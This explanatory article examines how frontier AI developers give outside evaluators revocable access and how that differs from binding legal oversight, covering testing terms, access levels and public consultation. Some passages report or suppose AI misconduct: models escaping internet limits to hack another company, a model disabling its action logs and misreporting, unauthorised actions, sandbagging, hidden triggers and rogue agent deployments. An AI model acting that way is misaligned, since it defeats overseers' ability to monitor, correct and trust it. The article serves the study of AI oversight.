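# Voluntary openness to outside critics and binding oversight of AI developers

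## Openness a company can withdraw and oversight it cannot refuse

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, which people who work on AI policy call frontier developers, test their own models, write their own safety rules and investigate their own accidents. They also involve some academics, nonprofit research groups, specialist testing firms and government institutes. In most cases no law requires them to involve outsiders, and the company decides whom to invite, what to show them and when to end their access.

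That practice came under pressure in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally bypassed the limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that in September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Several American states passed laws on independent checks of AI systems that year. The underlying dispute is whether a company's voluntary openness can substitute for oversight by a body with legal power over it.

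Voluntary accommodation is access, consultation or tolerance that a developer gives outside critics without a legal duty to do so. It is revocable if the developer can narrow or end it on its own and without penalty. Binding oversight is scrutiny by a body that can legally compel access or information and can punish a refusal. An external evaluator is any person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. An audit is a narrower kind of review that checks a company's practices and claims against a stated standard and ends in a formal opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on two activities: evaluation, which measures what a system or company is like, and verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true.

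### The main evaluating bodies

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.
- Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared public mission alongside profit, with outside investors and a product arm.
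- Transluce is a nonprofit AI lab that builds automated tools for examining AI systems and supplies them to evaluators, companies and governments.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).
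- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose own page now carries a new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center works through voluntary agreements with developers.

### Forms of voluntary accommodation

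Public comment requires the least of a company. The company publishes a draft rule, perhaps on how its models should handle a certain kind of request, and invites comments. Commenters see only public information, and the company does not have to reply to them.

In giving red-team access, a company invites outsiders to make a model misbehave, for example by getting it to produce dangerous instructions, and to report how they did it. Researchers who try this uninvited risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. This has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and legal action.

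Evaluators who test a model before release see it while the company can still change it. They usually query a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, through an API, an interface between programs. They learn a good deal about how the model answers but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, much less about the systems and working practices around it inside the company. METR published summaries of pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

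In an invited investigation, a company asks outsiders to establish what happened after something has gone wrong, and gives them access to some of its records and staff. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

Embedded evaluation goes furthest. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to systems, documents and staff comparable to that of an employee doing similar safety work. Charnock and colleagues count a small pilot in March 2026 as the first. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities new to the company.

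This order runs from the least an outsider can see to the most. But an outsider who can see more can't necessarily insist on more. An embedded evaluator may have no firmer right to stay than a commenter has to a reply. The developers' safety policies let each company judge what outside evaluation is appropriate or feasible. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's provide for it "as appropriate", and in OpenAI's, the company says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible".

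### The three powers of binding oversight

A body with binding oversight has three powers. It can compel a company to provide access or information. It can report what it finds without the company's consent. It can also impose a sanction or stop the activity, since the company could otherwise ignore its demands.

These powers depend on one another. An agency that can fine a company but not inspect it will learn of faults mostly from the company or the newspapers. If inspectors can't publish what they find, the public is left with the company's version. A regulator that can publish without the company's consent need not publish everything. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and they suggest redacted reports for the public, with full versions for boards and, in some cases, regulators. Such powers are familiar outside AI. American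 statutes and regulations provide for onsite inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Within AI, the European Union's AI Act gives officials powers over general-purpose models.

A law about evaluators may create no power over developers. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the law does not require any developer to use one. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit starting in 2028.

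### Distinctions that often blur

A voluntary arrangement need not be revocable. A company that freely signs a contract may owe something if it later withdraws. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mixed revocable and binding terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part by choice, and any of them could leave silently at any time before approving the use of its non-public information in the report. But none had the right to approve the published report as a whole.

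Contracts can be hard to enforce, because the evaluator is normally the only party that can do so, and it would be suing the company whose models it hopes to test next year. A change of government can also lead to new terms, even if the company hasn't asked for them. CAISI signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

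Independence is different from power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. It also requires that evaluators have the means to run and repeat tests, and the institutional continuity to keep going. A body can meet all these conditions and still be unable to make a company grant it access. METR once stated that it had piloted only informal evaluation procedures with developers, and had no formal arrangements or access commitments. Taking part in a test doesn't give a body control over it either. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks and tools and translated test data, but Singapore and the United Kingdom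 led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. A regulator, meanwhile, can have every legal power and still lose its independence by drifting towards the interests of the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture.

A legal power may also go unused. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but it will not lead to any audits until more than a year later. An agency may have the authority to demand documents but lack the staff to read them or the will to request them. The British institute is closer to the reverse. It has money, specialists and early access to leading models, but it gets that access through cooperation with the companies.

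### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

1. Who chooses the scrutineer? Studies of early audits found that in many supposedly external assessments the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope and might be able to veto bad results, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A legal mandate does not necessarily cure this. The Illinois law tells the developer to "retain" its own auditor.

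2. What may the scrutineer see? The answer can be a model's replies and nothing more, or it can extend to internal logs, training environments and interviews with staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to deny it.

3. Who controls publication? Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says and whether it appears. A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to remove confidential material before publication. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval. Its 2026 pilot dropped that and kept redaction, and METR mentioned a redaction explicitly only where it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

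4. Who pays? METR lives on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept large amounts of free model use. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out another approach: clients should generally pay a fair market rate, and Apollo refuses work where payment depends on the result. Both leave some dependence in place, since a company can stop the free use and a client can decline to come back.

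5. What follows a refusal? Under a voluntary arrangement the usual cost is embarrassment, and a silent exit removes even that. Under a statute the company may face a fine, an order or a court.

6. How long does the arrangement last? Three weeks of access can expose flaws in a monitoring system. It cannot show whether the company repaired them, or whether next season's model has new ones.

### One test result under three arrangements

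Suppose a company has announced the launch date of a model, and two weeks before that date an evaluator gives the model a hundred routine programming jobs. In twelve of them, the model switches off the software that records its actions, finishes the job and reports that nothing unusual happened.

When a company invites an evaluator to test a model, with a login and a confidentiality agreement, the evaluator reports any fault it finds before launch to the company. The company may well be grateful, postpone the launch and fix the fault. It may also reply that the test was artificial, revoke the evaluator's access and launch on time. The confidentiality agreement then prevents the evaluator from disclosing the fault, and the company can invite someone else to test the next model. People outside the company would have no way of telling which had happened.

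If the evaluator instead has a six-month contract with a right to publish after thirty days, subject to redaction of trade secrets, the company cannot end the access in week three without breaking the contract. It may argue that details of the recording software are confidential, and the published account may be vaguer as a result, but the finding still comes out. The contract does not restrict the launch, however, which happens about two weeks before the finding is published. The company is also free not to renew the contract in the sixth month.

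Under a statute that grants all three powers, an agency can order the company to hand over the logs of every similar run, including runs the evaluator never saw. It can also question the engineers, publish its conclusions over the company's objection and delay the launch. But someone has to find the twelve bad runs first, and if the agency has no one who can design a test to reveal them, it may learn of the fault only after an accident. The company will answer through its lawyers, and an appeal could last longer than the model stays on the market.

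### The two positions

Supporters of voluntary access can argue that it is faster. By March 2026, two years before Illinois's first mandated audits, METR had obtained the most capable internal models of four companies, along with their raw chains of thought (the working text a model produces on the way to an answer). Supporters can also point to expertise. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments to have the necessary technical skill, capacity and agility. They also report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release, and that developers then dealt with them. A third argument, that voluntary access encourages candour, is harder to document. Engineers will presumably speak more freely to a visitor who has come to help than to an inspector whose notes may reach a court, and Charnock and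 colleagues note that developers may fear the legal risk of what an embedded evaluator uncovers.

Supporters of enforceable access can grant nearly all of that. They worry about findings that would cost the developer money. A developer decides whether its own system is safe enough to release while it competes for customers. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, with pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An outside evaluator whose access depends on the same company feels some of the same pressure. METR says that its need for good working relationships affected the design of its pilot, including the silent exit, and gave it "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions,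 and the omitted claims were weak by its own description, so this is evidence of pressure but not of a distorted verdict. The pressure arose even though all four companies had agreed to take part.

Few people hold either position in its pure form. Brundage and colleagues describe auditing as a complement to regulation. Kalkar and colleagues object that independent evaluation now depends on the "goodwill" of a few companies, but they want lawmakers to build institutions around private evaluators. The main disagreement is over how far to trust that good experience with voluntary openness will continue. A test that leads to a quiet repair before launch serves the developer's interests as well as the public's, so a long run of such tests is weak evidence of what the same company would do with a result that could delay a release, prompt a lawsuit or damage its reputation.

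## Public comment, advisory boards and campaign groups

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) asked each team to run a trial with at least 500 people, on questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice. OpenAI said it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, "at least for now", and that they were meant to complement government regulation rather than replace it.

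OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the findings of ten teams, which a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team, Collective Dialogues, had American participants work out policies for AI assistants. Every resulting policy, even on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online leaned optimistic about AI. A company that surveys an online panel once may therefore get a result that overstates public optimism about AI and soon goes out of date. At the end of the programme, OpenAI planned to form a "Collective Alignment" team to build public views into its models.

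### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

The team's best-known exercise was a survey about the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI (2024) had published a first draft so that people could discuss the choices in it. For the survey, the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). All had to be able to read English.

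OpenAI showed each participant between five and twenty preselected prompts on contested subjects, with four possible replies to each. Participants ranked the replies and explained their choices, but did not review the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

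Participants did not help turn those disagreements into rules. In one procedure, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In another, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept the ones that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey had not covered, adopting some, deferring some and rejecting others. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with the people whose views they were meant to express.

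LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists some of the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants had supported allowing more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It also postponed a change to allow erotica for consenting adults. The refusal is easy to defend, since someone ranking four replies to a single prompt has little reason to think about a million personalised messages. But it means that public input settled only a point of wording, because OpenAI decided the questions on which it and the public disagreed.

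The changes reached the Model Spec quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for September 2025 credit "several other improvements" to public input, near the end of a longer list of revisions. They give no number, so nobody can calculate from them what share of the rules the survey changed, let alone how much it changed a released model's behaviour. The notes on the next three updates (October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026) mention no public consultation.

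OpenAI did go back to some of the participants. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the criteria people had written for judging replies could predict preferences among new replies. The follow-up involved 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. People preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The follow-up tested a measuring method and was not a second consultation on the rules. Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

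OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes to the Spec since 2024 have come from public feedback, including feedback forms and published criticism. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change. Staff from several departments approve the final text, and outsiders have no vote.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic gave the public a more direct part in drafting principles for its Claude models. It trains them partly by having a model judge which of two replies better fits a principle from a written list, which the company calls a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, tried replacing the company's list with one from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

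They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

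To choose among these, the team first used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, A and B. It then gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus", or GAC:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

The score multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with the statement. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, even though a clear majority of all participants is in favour. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 86% agreement in both groups would pass, with a score of about 0.74.

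The formula protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also leaves out the most contested questions. Participants proposed that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, but the public constitution included neither. It had no rule where the public was divided, so whoever trained the model would have to decide.

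Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the public's constitution and the company's shared roughly 50% of their concepts and values. The public's version gave more weight to objectivity and to accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small test model on each constitution. The two models performed equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories tested. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this work as a path towards more democratic and participatory alignment. The experiment suggests that a developer could use public rules without making its model worse, at least at that size and on those tests, but it can't show that a developer will use them.

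Little of the public constitution visibly reached a product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. Anthropic's constitution already covered about half of the public's concepts, so one principle out of 95 ideas understates how much the two documents agreed. It is still a small result for an exercise in which the public had supposedly written the whole document.

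Anthropic wrote its next constitution in a more conventional way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists mostly Anthropic staff as authors, along with several Claude models, and acknowledges feedback from external reviewers. Anthropic invited outside criticism when it published the document, and received some. *Claude's AI Constitution Series* (Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues) recommends tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Anthropic has also begun conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution. An article in Lawfare leaves open whether outside examiners will ever have meaningful authority to amend it.

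### Google's council and Meta's Oversight Board

A standing board could in principle keep pressing a company after a survey has ended. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on the ethics of AI. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google told Vox that it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board".

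Google had chosen every member of the council, so any objection to a member was also an objection to Google, and closing the council was the quickest way to end the argument. The council had no charter to protect it and no money of its own, so nothing prevented Google from closing it. The employees who forced the closure had no formal power over the council, but they had leverage because Google needed their work.

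Facebook, now Meta, made its Oversight Board much harder to abolish. In 2019 it committed $130 million to a trust that funds the board, and published a charter giving the board the final decision on whether particular posts stay on its platforms. Meta must carry out those rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

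On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful conduct and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations. It did not need the Oversight Board's approval for these changes, which affected far more posts than the board could review. The board at first welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking. In April it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and called on the company to assess their effects on human rights. At the same time, it also overruled Meta's decision to leave up three posts supporting the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. The ruling required Meta to remove the posts but not to change its new policy.

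The board is still the best evidence that a company can voluntarily accept binding limits on its own decisions. Its rulings bind Meta, sometimes when Meta would have preferred a different outcome. But Meta limited the board's power when it wrote the charter, and it kept control of the most consequential decisions.

### The subpoenas of 2025

Companies have less control over campaign groups, which pick their own subjects and don't need an invitation. In 2025 several such groups opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure and change the role of its nonprofit parent. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, was suing OpenAI over some of the same issues. OpenAI used that lawsuit to serve subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, on groups that had criticised it. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven nonprofits had received them.

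Encode, a small advocacy group, had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring and was a sponsor of SB 53, a California AI safety bill then before the legislature. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August with a subpoena. By his account, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' conduct, described a broader demand. He said OpenAI had asked his group to identify every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public it had discussed the restructuring with.

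Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of litigation. He argued that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them and saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate critics.

Kwon's argument has some force, because a company facing a wealthy opponent can reasonably want to know whether he is funding the groups that support him. But a list of donors and any correspondence with Musk would have answered that question. Messages with legislators about a safety bill, or the names of journalists, go well beyond it. The subpoenas became controversial inside OpenAI too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Calvin said he had not handed over the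 documents. SB 53 became law in September 2025.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, its critics were at a disadvantage. OpenAI was a party to a lawsuit, so it could use a court's authority to demand the critics' papers, but they were not parties and had no such means of demanding OpenAI's. Answering a subpoena also takes lawyers and time, which is a far greater burden, in proportion, for a group with a handful of staff than for OpenAI.

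### What a duty to respond would add

American government agencies also consult the public on rules they mostly write themselves, but their duty to consult is legally enforceable. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, accept written comments and explain the basis of the final rule. Courts have held that the agency must respond to significant comments. Someone harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency failed to answer a serious objection.

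Courts can block a rule when an agency fails to address important objections. The Food and Drug Administration once required processors to heat and salt smoked fish to levels that would prevent botulism. Commenters objected that this would make smoked whitefish impossible to sell, and the agency did not answer them. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air pollution plan because the majority thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to explain whether the plan still made sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

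Neither ruling told the agency what to decide. An agency may reject every comment it receives, provided it gives adequate reasons, and after losing in court it can often issue much the same rule with a better explanation. The duty therefore gives critics less power than a vote would, but it lets them choose what to object to. OpenAI's participants could respond only to the prompts they were given. Under such a duty, a commenter on a draft Model Spec could attack a rule that OpenAI had not thought to ask about, and OpenAI would have to answer.

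Such a duty might have changed little about OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content, because the company gave its reason. It would have mattered more at Meta in January 2025. Meta would have had to publish its new rules as a draft and deal with objections before the rules took effect, instead of hearing from its own board three months later.

The procedure is slow, and well-funded companies and trade associations can submit longer and better-documented comments than anyone else. OpenAI updated the Model Spec four times between September 2025 and August 2026, and a full comment period for each small edit would delay useful changes as well as harmful ones. A legislature could limit the duty to major changes, but it would have to define them. It would also have to give someone the right to sue. A company can voluntarily promise to answer every serious comment, as Meta has promised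 to answer its board, but a commenter who gets an evasive answer can only complain again.

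## Testing by invited outsiders before a model is released

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their most powerful AI models. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

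The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits each company to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies were to test for misuse, harm to society and national security risks, and to involve independent experts for every major release. A fact sheet quoted by CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, added that outside security testing would come before release. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than every model then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

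The commitments do not say how many outsiders a company must invite, how long they should have, which version of the model they should see or whether they may publish. A company could claim to have complied after giving two specialists access for a weekend. There is also no penalty for breaking the commitments. The White House called them a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

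### From invitation to published report

The developer starts by deciding what it wants tested and whom to ask. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of request. In one, an independent evaluation, an outside group applies its own methods to an early version of a model. Groups that tested GPT-5 this way looked at areas including hacking, deception and planning laboratory biology. In another, OpenAI asks specialists to try a model on tasks from their own work and judge how much it would help a novice.

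The third kind is a review of the company's own experiment. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the computing power to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods instead. It changed the experiment on their advice and explained why it rejected their other recommendations. American agencies must give similar explanations to people who comment on their proposed rules, but unlike those commenters, OpenAI's reviewers could not have gone to court over a bad reason.

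Testers then sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Under the contract excerpts it has published, the tester's own results and the terms of the contract are confidential. A tester may publish non-commercial research if it reveals nothing confidential and OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it quotes does not limit refusals to those two grounds.

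One excerpt exempts results from confidentiality if they come from a version that OpenAI has released to the public. This exemption is of limited use because testing usually happens on unreleased versions. For example, a tester might find that an early version disables its own monitoring software. If OpenAI then trains away the fault, or believes it has, and releases only the later version, the tester still needs permission to describe what the early version did. The same excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding is unlikely to affect anyone's decision to use the model.

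What a test result means also depends on which version of the model the tester receives. If a model refuses to help design a toxin, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but learned to refuse. The tester can find out with a "helpful-only" version, which will answer harmful requests. Access to the model's chain of thought can reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. OpenAI says it provides both when an evaluation needs them, but by default it supplies versions intended for the public.

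Practical difficulties can limit testers as much as the contract does. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. Testers also face tight query limits and software faults that appear only after hours of testing. Companies often won't promise not to train on the test questions, so a later model may do well because it was trained on them.

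Outside testers usually have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had a week or less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, testers can run tests they already have and find obvious faults, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

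In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Some people testing its o3 model had less than a week, whereas a tester of GPT-4 had been given six months and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it is less help to testers who don't yet know what to look for. Longer testing also has a drawback, because a developer may change the model so much in 20 days that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

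Developers normally publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards often include little detail about outside testers' methods and sometimes don't name the testers. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without saying who carried them out, so readers don't know whom to ask about them. Some evaluators publish their own fuller reports after the company has reviewed them.

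Evaluators can avoid these terms by testing models that anyone can download. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three, done without any company's involvement, covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR didn't need the developers' permission to test these models, but it had to wait until they were released.

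### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that developers, evaluators and governments can specify what a tester received. They start from a distinction common in software testing. Black-box access lets a tester send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access exposes all of them.

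| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including chains of thought, helpful-only versions and the option to switch off safety filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, assurances about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds further training on the tester's own data, and the probabilities behind each answer | Adds detailed accounts of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
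| AL3 | Adds full access to internal states and safety filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, with full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

Testers who can only sample a model's replies can miss rare dangerous ones. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a reply that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can calculate the likelihood of that exact reply without repeated sampling, but only for replies the tester has thought to check.

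One kind of access can't fully make up for another. A hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave may be easy to find by examining the model's internals but very hard to find by asking it questions, even for a tester who has seen all the training data. Extra documents also help little if testers don't have time to read them.

By this standard, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluators had too little time for even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues believe developers could offer AL2 now, since companies have given outsiders most of its components at various times. They know of no outside evaluator that has received white-box access to a closed model, one the public can't download. But they based their levels on published information, and a company may have granted more access in private.

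Brundage and colleagues similarly conclude that, up to December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. A few had more, but they typically assessed a model once, under a confidential contract written for that assessment, and nobody repeated the work when the company changed its system. The paper proposes four "assurance levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best existing work at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

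These two papers are only partly independent. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose work would benefit from deeper access. These staff are also among the few people who know the terms of access first-hand. Anthropic's own system card, at least, reports the week allowed for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

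### Researchers without an invitation

Many people who find faults in AI models have no agreement with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected such researchers. Stanford HAI, a university institute that published a summary of the paper, says companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. The paper proposes that developers adopt safe harbours. Security researchers already have more settled rules for reporting flaws in ordinary software.

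In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, declined to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI models from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours to protect auditors and independent researchers who follow accepted practices. That condition is meant to avoid excusing people who cause harm. The 2023 White House commitments had included prizes or bounties for outsiders who report flaws, but a bounty programme protects only the research that the company chooses to include.

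### Governments as invited testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also test models before release, by agreement with the developers. The original American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered major new models before and after release. CAISI has renegotiated those agreements and, in 2026, signed others with Google, Microsoft and xAI, MeriTalk reported. That brought the number of developers with agreements to at least five, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

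Governments have received more access than most private evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, separate filters that screen users' requests and models' answers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the institutes also saw how the safeguards were built and which weaknesses the companies had already recorded. With that information, testers can attack the weak points directly instead of spending most of a short evaluation looking for them.

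A public body can also publish unwelcome findings about a company that cooperates with it. In August 2026 the British institute reported that, during one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. But the institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer supplies it. If a developer withholds its riskiest internal model, the institute may not know it exists. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models without an agreement, but like METR it could do so only because anyone can download them.

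Paying for larger government teams or handing the work to the private auditors that Brundage and colleagues favour would not remove this limit. The auditors would still need the developer's consent unless a law required the developer to give them access.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went beyond testing models due for release and examined whether the AI agents that companies were already using internally could escape control. METR received access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models are never released, so a test tied to a launch date can miss much of the risk.

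METR looked for a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It borrowed a framework from criminal investigation and assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). METR combined its own tests with company information, published research and the results of an earlier exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's monitoring system.

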